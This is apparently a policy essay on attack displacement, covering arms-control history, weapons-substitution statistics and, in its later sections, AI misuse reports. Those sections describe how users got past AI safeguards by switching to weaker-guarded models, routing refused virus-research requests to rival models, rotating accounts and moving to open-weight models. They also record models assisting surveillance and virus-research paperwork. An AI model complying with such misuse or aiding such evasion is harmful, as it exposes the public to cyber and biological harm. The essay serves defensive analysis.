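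The danger was smaller than it seemed. Test results in the Soviet records show that the missiles were less accurate than American intelligence had assumed. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the ability attributed to it in the early 1980s. Some projections of its warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s were also as high as 14,000, but Norris and Cochran estimate that it had slightly under 10,000 strategic warheads of every kind in 1985. A defender who fears displacement can overestimate it, and the United States built new weapons partly because it had overestimated this danger.

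The freeze on launchers held. The United States gave up little, because it had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054 before the talks began. The Soviet Union had been deploying 200 to 300 new land- and submarine-based missiles a year, according to Krepon (2009). The treaty probably prevented fewer than the 1,000 to 1,500 missiles that five more years at that rate would have added, because Podvig's count of modern Soviet land-based missiles rose only from 1,254 in 1970 to 1,293 in 1972.

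The next agreement, SALT II, would have limited each side to 2,250 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association. The two countries signed it in June 1979, but it never came into force. The United States still retired a missile submarine in 1985 to stay within the treaty's limit on MIRV missiles, according to Norris and Cochran.

### A banned weapon built in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, banned every type of biological weapon, so states had no permitted type to switch to. But it did not provide for inspections, an omission that Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) attributes to Cold War mistrust. Each superpower suspected the other of continuing its weapons work under cover of defensive research, and Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would be American spies.

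The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while greatly expanding its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) reports that the programme employed 65,000 people at its peak, compared with about 3,400 in the American programme during the Cold War. The Soviet programme continued in Russia at least into the 1990s.

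The order of events does not show whether the convention caused the expansion. The Soviet programme began in the 1920s. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971, and its leaders approved the expansion at the end of that year, a few months before signing the convention. Soviet leaders may have reasoned that a secret arsenal would be more valuable once their rivals had none. They may also have assumed that the Americans were cheating, or wanted a larger programme regardless of the treaty.

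Most of what is known about the programme comes from people who worked in its civilian branch, and even the managers there were not cleared to know why the leadership made such decisions. It is therefore reasonable to say that the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but not that it caused the expansion.

In either case, the Soviet Union kept pursuing the banned weapons in secret, rather than shifting to others. Hiding is one of the responses that Jackson and colleagues list for terrorist groups. Judged by the number of declared weapons, the convention would have looked like a complete success.

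The United States is closer to an example of substitution. It decided that its nuclear weapons were enough to deter other states, including from using biological weapons. But it already had those nuclear weapons, so it was deciding to do without biological weapons rather than to build up its nuclear ones.

States have also tried to get around a ban by exploiting gaps in its coverage. Some reportedly developed agents to fall outside the controls on chemical weapons, and governments later extended the lists of controlled chemicals.

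### Whether weapons programmes replace one another

If states treat weapons as substitutes, those that cannot get nuclear weapons should turn to chemical or biological ones, which journalists and officials have often called "the poor man's atomic bomb". *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) tested this prediction by combining new data on which countries had pursued or possessed chemical and biological weapons with existing data on nuclear programmes. The data are yearly records for up to 187 countries from 1945 to 2000.

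They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country that has not yet pursued a weapon will start in a given year. A hazard ratio of 2 means a condition doubles that chance, and a ratio of 0.5 means the condition halves it. Poor Toulabi later repeated the analysis with a different dataset on chemical and biological programmes. The table gives the results of both analyses before controlling for factors such as wealth and alliances.

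| A country that already | Starts to pursue | Hazard ratio, Horowitz and Narang | Hazard ratio, Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Pursues nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | 8.0 | 3.1 (not significant) |
| Possesses nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Almost 0 | 2.4 (not significant) |
| Pursues chemical weapons | Biological weapons | 14.7 | 67.0 |
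| Pursues nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Possesses nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Almost 0 | 0.8 (not significant) |

Horowitz and Narang concluded that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes generally go together while states are pursuing them. But states that acquire nuclear weapons seem to lose interest in the other two, and some give them up. Horowitz and Narang took this as support for the idea that chemical and biological weapons are a "poor man's atomic bomb", a substitute that states no longer seem to need once they have nuclear weapons.

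Poor Toulabi objects that the method itself produced the near-zero ratios. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear state already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones, and most had biological weapons too. A state cannot start to pursue weapons it already has, so the model was almost certain to show no nuclear state starting a chemical programme. Many of these states also kept their chemical weapons for years after acquiring nuclear ones, which they would have had little reason to do if nuclear weapons had replaced them.

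This objection to the statistics is convincing, but the history of individual decisions partly supports Horowitz and Narang. Even Poor Toulabi says the United States gave up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones.

The results also depend on which version of the data is used. Poor Toulabi found that the file Horowitz and Narang had analysed did not match the tables in their article. Seven countries had different dates, and another seven programmes were missing. The link between pursuing nuclear weapons and starting a biological programme was no longer significant with the published tables. Poor Toulabi concludes that nuclear programmes have no significant effect on chemical or biological ones. The ratio of 2.6 in the table is significant, but it falls to 1.6 and loses significance once the model includes the controls.

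All these estimates depend on very few cases. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only five countries pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time, for a total of 60 country-years out of more than 7,000.

The best-supported finding is that chemical and biological weapons programmes tend to occur together. This counts against the idea that governments simply substitute one for the other, but it does not show that stopping one programme would stop the other. A government that feels threatened may start both for the same reason, and if a treaty blocked one, it might put more money into the other.

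Both analyses test whether members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most states have joined, are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but neither directly tests whether members are more likely to start a chemical or biological programme. The model also counts only the start of a programme. The Soviet Union already had biological weapons in 1972, so the model leaves out the huge expansion of its programme after that.

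### Bans on a whole category

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans all chemical weapons and uses inspectors to check compliance. Almost every state joined within ten years. Poor Toulabi lists the United States, China, South Korea, India, South Africa and France among the states that stopped pursuing or possessing chemical weapons around the time they signed and ratified it. France gave up its stock in the late 1980s because it intended to join, and ended its research programme in 1993. The ban did not stop the Syrian government from using chemical weapons in its civil war.

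India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974, long before the chemical weapons ban took effect in 1997. It tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and the timing means those tests could easily be mistaken for displacement caused by the ban.

In Poor Toulabi's analysis, members of the chemical convention were about a tenth as likely as other states to start a chemical programme, and members of the biological convention were about a fifth as likely to start a biological one. Horowitz and Narang's data showed no significant effect for either. Even the larger estimates may be weak evidence that the treaties worked, because states that don't want a weapon are the most willing to sign a ban on it. The data also end in 2000, only three years after the chemical convention took effect.

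The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests, opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, nevertheless lists only ten tests since then, four by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea. The treaty did not cause all of this decline, because the last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992. But it set up an international network to detect tests, so a secret test is now more likely to be discovered.

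The partial ban of 1963 may have helped make this possible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and an agreement to limit the size of underground explosions in 1974. The Nuclear Museum credits the partial ban with opening a new era of cooperation. A limit that leaves a route open can therefore be worth having if it makes the next limit easier to negotiate. However, the complete ban came 33 years after the partial one, and the superpowers tested underground for most of that time.

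### How states differ from small groups

One state's restraint can lead others to show restraint, but it doesn't always. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, but the United States carried out 14 tests in 1986, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987 with 23. When the Soviet Union stopped again in October 1991, France stopped too in April 1992 and the United States that October, although France carried out a last series in 1995 and 1996. The American decision to give up biological weapons helped persuade Canada to end its offensive research. The Soviet Union expanded its own program in response to the same decision, or at least was not deterred by it.

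Inspections can deter a state from breaking a ban by raising its chance of being caught. Suppose that cheating in secret is worth 20 units to a state, but that it loses 100 if its rival finds out and resumes building the weapon. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worthwhile only if 20 is greater than 100 × *p*, so a 20% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. Discovery was close to certain for a missile silo visible from a satellite, but the chance may have been well below 20% for biological weapons, which a state can develop in ordinary-looking laboratories.

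Negotiators limited missile silos but not the warheads inside them, and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, partly because they could verify only silos and atmospheric tests without inspections. Arsenals and testing then grew where growth was hardest to observe. A defender who counts only what is easy to see may therefore underestimate displacement, whether or not the attackers are states.

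Small groups lack most of the reasons states have for keeping an agreement. A terrorist group generally has no rival whose arsenal it hopes to limit, so it gains nothing when others give up a weapon. A defender also cannot easily let it use one route in return for leaving another alone. But a group has far less money and far fewer specialists than a state, so if it loses its only practical route, it may have nothing comparable to turn to. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could spend years developing a new generation of missiles when arms control limited the number of launchers.

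A treaty that states obey may still make an attack route harder for these groups, even though they never signed it. A state that destroys its stocks leaves less to steal, and one that never builds a large programme does not train thousands of people whom others might later try to recruit.

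## AI misuse: what developers and evaluators have observed

AI developers try to stop people from using their models for crime, espionage or weapons work. They train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (programs that detect and block such requests) and ban accounts. A user stopped by these safeguards can try to get past them, open a new account, turn to another company's model, download an open-weight model or work without AI. Developers can read much of what their users ask for, so they know more about attempted misuse than the police usually know about attempted burglary, but they cannot see what people do after leaving their service.

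Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of the company's Claude models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons research and illicit distillation, in which a rival company trains its own model on Claude's answers without permission. The people involved used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, or Mythos, which is not open to the public. Both have stronger safeguards than the other models.

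One would expect this pattern if strong safeguards on one model send malicious users to others, but also if Fable was too new to attract many attackers, if hardly anyone had access to Mythos, if attackers gave up, or if Anthropic missed some of the misuse.

### Why Fable and Mythos hardly appear

Restricted access is enough to explain the absence of Mythos. Lack of interest is less likely, because some attackers clearly want the strongest models. A Russian-speaking criminal group that broke into an AI company's systems was looking for a Claude model Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed.

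Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June 2026, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so attackers could have used it on only 84 of the 274 days that the cases cover. Anthropic describes about 36 cases, excluding distillation. Suppose that these were spread evenly over the period and that Fable, with ordinary safeguards, would have attracted a tenth of the misuse once it was available. We would then expect about one Fable case, with a 33% chance of seeing none. At three tenths, we would expect about three cases, with a 3% chance of seeing none. The late launch could therefore explain the absence of Fable cases by itself if attackers are slow to take up new models, but probably not if they are quick.

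The launch announcement also says that Fable's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. If Anthropic attributes those requests to the model that answered them, some attempts to misuse Fable would appear in its records as misuse of Opus or Sonnet. Anthropic would have caused this shift deliberately, and the user might not have noticed it.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, since it acknowledges that its safeguards worked unevenly. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards were less consistent with that user's other requests. In a surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Fable's stronger classifiers should catch more misuse, but anyone skilled enough to get past them would also be harder to find.

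Some would-be attackers may have given up, but Anthropic could hardly see this in its records. There is a little evidence that Fable's reputation matters. ReliaQuest (2026), a security company, quotes a criminal forum user who said of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that "even the smartest model will be useless for our purposes" without a way around its restrictions. Safeguards seem to have put this person off these models, but it is unclear whether the person then chose another model or stopped.

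### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for actual or potential harm. Before Fable existed, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher had already risen from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

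Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things. Users asked for less help preparing malicious software and more help working inside networks they had already entered. However, the analysis covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The higher-risk share could also have risen because the mix of people using Claude changed. If the number of higher-risk users had stayed the same and about 60% of the low-risk ones had left, perhaps for another company's model, the share would have risen by the same amount. That is an extreme assumption, and Guru and colleagues believe that the number of attackers using AI is growing. But the example shows why a developer cannot infer displacement from the mix of accounts it bans.

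### Users who changed models

Individual cases provide better evidence. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, wanted to use leading American models to improve its own models' cyber skills. It began with Fable but gave up on it after the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which Anthropic reports they chose "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers, so the other company's model was the real replacement for Fable.

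All four premises of the original argument hold for Zhipu, which had an alternative available, noticed the defence, was able to switch and apparently expected the new model to work nearly as well. But Zhipu is an AI company with expert staff, and a lone fraudster may know much less about which models have weak safeguards.

A platform's developer can also switch models on users' behalf. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have given a virus more dangerous properties. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

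These scientists did not have to notice the safeguard, find another model or learn how to use it, so the platform had reduced their switching cost (*s* in the earlier mathematical models) to almost nothing. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days and then sent more of the biology requests to other companies' models. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents.

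In a second biology case, a researcher working on a virus with pandemic potential kept using Claude but had to use weaker models, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, far less than a more capable model could have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but if the estimate is right, this was benign displacement, because the safeguard prevented most of the help.

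Other scientists had no reason to switch, because Anthropic's classifiers did not block their research. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for them on another family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and this research could also have served medical purposes.

A refusal can also send a user back to methods that do not need AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

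The user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The campaign may not have needed a model to plan it, since the user also described 300 people working on influence operations in that province. The posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, but probably not because of the refusal. By the user's count, fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received more than 300 shares or comments.

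### New accounts and stolen ones

Many users respond to a ban by changing only their account. Operators affiliated with Alibaba were using a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, and when Anthropic banned the pool, they quickly moved their traffic to a second one. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts.

Criminals also steal other people's access to AI. A hacktivist campaign in 2026 ran for a month entirely on stolen credentials, so its requests looked like those of legitimate customers. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) reports that another campaign took AI login details from more than 30,000 exposed files.

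These attackers stayed with the same model, so a count of which models people misuse would show no displacement. If the developer did not recognise returning users, the count could even make a ban look successful. Developers should therefore test safeguards against both the methods they have already seen and attackers who adapt.

### Using several models at once

OpenAI notes that the same attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. In a dating scam that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, Claude chatted as more than 4,700 invented people, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for human workers, and an image model made profile pictures. Because each model did a different job, losing one could have made the others less useful. But attackers who already have accounts with several AI companies can quickly move work from one to another.

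Displacement is difficult to prove. OpenAI once told Anthropic about people who kept returning to OpenAI's platform after being caught, and Anthropic then independently found a political influence operation in Kenya. The person behind it may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's bans, or may have used both companies' models from the start. To find out which, the companies would need to compare when each account was active.

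Some alternatives that look independent run on other developers' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examined Xanthorox, an underground service. Its sellers advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for criminals, but it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. The security company Rapid7 (2026) also found that most underground AI services seem to repackage commercial or open-weight models.

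Google reported in February that criminals struggled to build their own models. By May, its Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale", but heavier use does not mean that attackers had stopped depending on commercial developers. Google disabled the accounts behind Xanthorox. Disabling such accounts can affect all of a service's customers at once, as when police closed a booter that supplied smaller booters.

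Buyers also risk being cheated. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Such fraud makes switching riskier for criminals who lack the skills to check what they have bought.

### Whether criminals are moving to open-weight models

Switching to open-weight models is an obvious way for attackers to avoid safeguards. ReliaQuest concluded in June 2026 that criminals' preference had shifted towards such models, including Qwen and Mistral. Users of criminal forums knew that these models were less capable but considered them more predictable, because no company could interrupt the users' work.

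Check Point (2026), another security company, came to nearly the opposite conclusion based on activity in January and February. Criminals wanted to run their own models but found them weak and prone to errors, and the hardware cost from $5,000 to more than $50,000. They kept using commercial models and compared the restrictions that different companies imposed.

The few months between these findings do not explain the disagreement. In July an analyst at the security company Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required considerable expertise and computing power. In August THE Journal reported Check Point's view that attackers were increasingly choosing mainstream platforms.

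Each company's own research is also more mixed than its headline. Elsewhere, ReliaQuest lists open-weight models as one of several options, along with manipulating commercial models. Check Point Research (2026) calls the use of self-hosted models "growing but still limited in practice", and its next digest quotes a forum user who recommends them as a way to avoid monitoring. Both companies could be right if open-weight models are gaining users from a small base. For example, if their share of criminal use had risen from 5% to 15%, one company could accurately report a shift and the other that most criminals had not switched.

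Neither company has published a count that would settle the question. Both rely heavily on forum posts, where people who have just been refused are probably more likely to complain than others. Check Point adds that skilled attackers leave few traces in open forums. Both companies also sell protection against the threats they describe.

The trade in stolen logins is better evidence because it reflects what criminals do as well as what they write. They would have less reason to steal access to commercial models if free ones worked equally well for them. But stolen access also hides their identity and gives them computing power that someone else pays for, so the trade doesn't prove that commercial models are much better.

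### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers lose less by moving to open-weight models when the best of those models are more capable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how capable they are at cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls.

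AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 would normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
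|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The summary leaves out DeepSeek's poor result on the simulated network. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the best available model, because an attacker can choose GLM-5.2.

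The longer lag on the network attack may matter more for serious crime, which requires a model to carry a plan through many steps. But AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what any of these models could do against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

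The estimate may not hold for later models. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI does not know whether open-weight developers will match these models as quickly as they matched earlier ones. The tests covered only cyber capabilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are much lower than Check Point's because they are prices for models that a company hosts. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring by any host needs suitable hardware, which a state can easily afford but which is a serious expense for a petty criminal.

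### What a delay of a few months is worth

A safeguard on a closed model can withhold a capability only until an open-weight model offers it too. After that, attackers lose little by switching to the open-weight model, and nobody can ban them or withdraw the copies they have downloaded. In terms of the first worked example, the harm done by the route they move to, *h*, approaches the harm done by the route they left. The safeguard still stops people who lack the money or skill to run an open-weight model, but not a determined expert.

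Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, and argues that the same person could now do this with an open-weight model. The two closed models flagged only ten of the hacker's requests in more than 1,000 sessions, so the hacker had little reason to switch.

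This argument is strong for routine hacking, which no longer requires the newest models, but weaker for attacks that only the newest models make possible. An attacker who has to use an open-weight model stays several months behind for as long as the lag lasts, because closed models keep improving. Uren recommends that governments concentrate on strengthening their computer systems, but that takes time, and AISI values the lag because it provides some of the time needed.

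Suppose that a new closed model can find a certain set of software flaws, that only defenders can use it for this purpose, and that they repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. The longer an open-weight model takes to catch up, the smaller the share of flaws still open to attack when it does.

| Lag | Flaws still unrepaired |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 52% |
| 7 months | 32% |
| 10 months | 20% |

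The 15% figure is hypothetical, but the pattern holds at any steady rate of repair. A shorter lag leaves attackers more unrepaired weaknesses to use, and no lag helps if defenders repair nothing.

Delay helps even against dangers that have no list of flaws to repair, because it shortens the time people are exposed to the extra risk. If a capability added 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of a large epidemic, as the median expert's answers in the survey by Williams and colleagues imply, then keeping it from attackers for six more months would avoid about 0.6 points. That reduction is substantial because the harm is so large, though withholding the capability permanently would avoid much more risk.

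Safeguards on closed models may also affect how long the lag lasts. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's distillation campaign. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities even when the exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. Blocking distillation could therefore slow the improvement of open-weight models, but Zhipu's move from Fable to a rival's model suggests that one company acting alone can only partly achieve this.

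### Removing dangerous material before release

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most control over how people use the model, but still chooses what to train it on. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

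The change doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could not have removed without making the model less useful to everyone. Anthropic's finding about distillation also implies that models can become better at dangerous tasks without being trained on them directly.

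Unlike classifiers and bans, this kind of safeguard stays with the model when someone downloads it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Someone with enough data and computing power could try to train the missing skills back in, but that takes more work than running the model as it is.

Attackers can also choose another open-weight model whose developer removed nothing. Moonshot's decision therefore helps most while its model is well ahead of other open-weight models, because anyone who wants the missing skills must then use a model that is worse at other things. Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general capability index on 3 December. If a rival releases an equally capable model without removing such material, attackers will be able to switch to it while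 giving up almost nothing.

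## Choosing defences against catastrophic misuse

To compare defences, a government or company has to estimate how much harm remains after attackers have responded. Suppose that a defence blocks attacks that would have done harm *H* in total. A share *d* of the blocked attacks goes ahead by another route, and each of these does *r* times as much harm as the original would have done. The net gain is

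*H*(1 − *dr*).

The fraction of a defence's gain that remains after attackers switch routes is 1 − *dr*, where *d* is the share of blocked attacks that move to other routes and *r* is the harm those routes do relative to the blocked one. The defence breaks even when *dr* equals 1. If half of the blocked attacks move (*d* = 0.5) to equally harmful routes (*r* = 1), half of the gain remains. If the same share moves to routes that do three times as much harm (*r* = 3), 1 − *dr* is −0.5, and the defence does more harm than good.

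In the running example, if all of A's users move to B, then *H* is 80, *d* is 1 and *r* is 0.6, so the net gain is 32, as before.

Estimates of displacement usually concern *d*, but *r* matters just as much. If a tenth of blocked attackers move to a route ten times as harmful, they cancel the whole gain. The formula also leaves out the cost of the defence, which a defender has to subtract, and any diffusion of benefits, which they have to add.

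### Broad and narrow defences

Suppose a defender can either block route A, which is a narrow defence, or adopt a broad defence that halves the harm done by every route. Judged by past attacks, blocking A is much better, because it leaves an average harm of 10, compared with 45 for the broad defence. But if all of A's users switch to B, blocking A leaves 58, while the broad defence still leaves 45. Halving the harm from every route doesn't change how the routes rank by harm, so it gives attackers no new reason to switch.

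The last column of the table shows how much a broad defence would need to reduce harm on every route to do as well as blocking A.

| Share of A's users who move to B | Average harm after blocking A | Equivalent cut on every route |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 89% |
| 18% | 19 | 79% |
| 50% | 34 | 62% |
| 73% | 45 | 50% |
| 100% | 58 | 36% |

Blocking A is therefore better than halving everything unless nearly three quarters of A's users switch routes, a larger share than most studies of crime have found. But if they switch to route D, which does 150 units of harm, blocking A becomes the worse choice once 29% have switched. The case for broad defences therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can switch to a more harmful route.

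Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought that biological attackers could often get around defences against specific agents. His *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (2009) criticised American plans to stockpile about half a billion doses of drugs and vaccines against a short list of diseases and toxins. He compared this to strengthening the Maginot Line, the French border forts that the German army went around in 1940. A new drug or vaccine typically took about ten years to develop, largely in public view, while attackers could prepare faster and in secret.

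Danzig wanted officials to judge every proposal by its flexibility. For example, postal workers may be able to deliver medicines faster than people can collect them from distribution points, but only distribution points can vaccinate people. An official who expects one particular attack would choose postal delivery, while one who expects to be surprised might accept the slower system or pay to maintain both.

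The best objection to broad medical defences is that they are very hard to make, as Danzig accepted. Researchers have looked for drugs that work against many infections and for ways to boost the immune system temporarily, but their limited success against natural diseases suggests that neither will come easily. Danzig saw more promise in designing and manufacturing a specific treatment quickly once doctors have identified the pathogen. But even if this took only a few weeks, it might be too slow against an attacker who can strike repeatedly.

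Physical protection avoids much of this difficulty. A good respirator filters out particles whichever microbe they carry, and better ventilation and air filters reduce the spread of airborne diseases, including new ones. But respirators protect only people who have them and know when to wear them, so they work best with early detection. These measures do little against diseases that spread through food or touch and nothing against an attack on a power grid, so whether they count as a broad defence depends on which attack routes the defender is worried about.

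### When a narrow defence is better

Some attack routes are so much more harmful than the rest that blocking them is worthwhile even if every attacker switches to another route. Danzig estimates that biological and nuclear attacks can do about ten times as much harm as attacks with other weapons. If every attacker blocked from using these weapons switches to explosives, *d* is 1 and *r* is about 0.1, so about nine tenths of the gain remains.

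Controls on nuclear weapons are the clearest success for a narrow defence. Governments control a few materials and activities that anyone building a nuclear weapon would need. By 2009 the number of nuclear states had grown only from five to nine, and nobody had found a nuclear weapon in terrorists' hands. Danzig warns against expecting the same from controls on biological materials, which are far more common and have many legitimate uses.

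Many attackers are also unable or unwilling to switch methods. Danzig judges that terrorists tend to avoid risk and copy one another, so most prefer familiar explosives to a biological programme that would take more time and money and might fail. The groups that did start such programmes were well funded, could plan far ahead and had somewhere to work undisturbed. Stopping bombers is therefore unlikely to push many of them towards biological weapons.

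The same inclination to imitate could make a single success very harmful. Danzig fears that one effective biological attack would inspire others, as successful hijackings did. In that case, a narrow defence that prevents the first success would also prevent its imitations, a benefit that the formula omits unless *H* includes the imitations.

Broad defences may also cost more. In the running example, halving the harm from every route prevents 45 units, while blocking A prevents 32 even if everyone moves to B. If the broad defence costs more than 1.4 times as much, blocking A does more good for the money. Using both defences lowers the average harm to 29 if everyone moves to B. If attackers instead turn to D, adding the broad defence cuts the average from 130 to 65. The broad defence is therefore useful to a defender who wants to block A but worries about what attackers will do next.

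### Protecting one target among many

In *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) uses displacement to argue against protecting most individual targets. There are so many possible targets that the chance of an attack on any particular one is close to zero, and terrorists who find one protected can usually choose another. Mueller would compare each protective measure with doing nothing and using the money saved to rebuild and compensate victims.

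For a single shopping centre among thousands, *d* and *r* may both be close to 1, so protecting it does almost nothing for the country, as in Bier's model of many similar targets.

Mueller's argument is weaker when one target would cause far more harm than the others. If an attack on a particular industrial site could kill thousands of people in the surrounding city, attackers who turn to a shopping centre instead will do much less damage. Mueller also assumes that almost all attackers will switch targets, although many burglars and car thieves did not. Rebuilding and compensation are a reasonable alternative to protection when buildings are damaged, but a poor one when an epidemic kills millions.

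The argument does not apply to defences that aren't tied to a target, such as arresting the attackers or controlling something they need. If anything, it is a reason to spend less on guarding places and more on those defences.

### Steps that many routes share

A defender can often find one step that several routes share. In the running example, suppose A and B both require a certain purchase, and controls on that purchase halve the harm from each. Average harm falls to 45.5, almost the same as if the defence had covered all three routes. Attackers have no reason to move to C, because it does 20 units of harm and A still does 50.

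Mair and Mair (2003), in *A Complementary Approach to Bioterrorism Prevention*, borrow from criminology the idea that offenders weigh effort, risk, reward and the excuses they can make to themselves. They argue that a defender need not block every step towards a weapon, because blocking one necessary step stops the attack. If an attack takes five steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each, it succeeds about a third of the time. Halving the chance of completing any one step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

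AI developers use several layers of safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes layers in a model's training, in the product built around it and in monitoring after release. If three layers each stop half of all attempts, and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in eight gets through. But the failures will often be related, because someone skilled enough to defeat one layer has a better than average chance against the next.

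A company's safeguards on its own model are a narrow defence, however many layers they have, because a user can avoid them all by switching to another model. More than 50 experts discussed this problem in Washington in June 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), participants thought safeguards on AI models were necessary but insufficient, and wanted further layers in biological supply chains and in detection and response. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim goes further, saying in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the "vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Such measures work equally well whether an attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or none.

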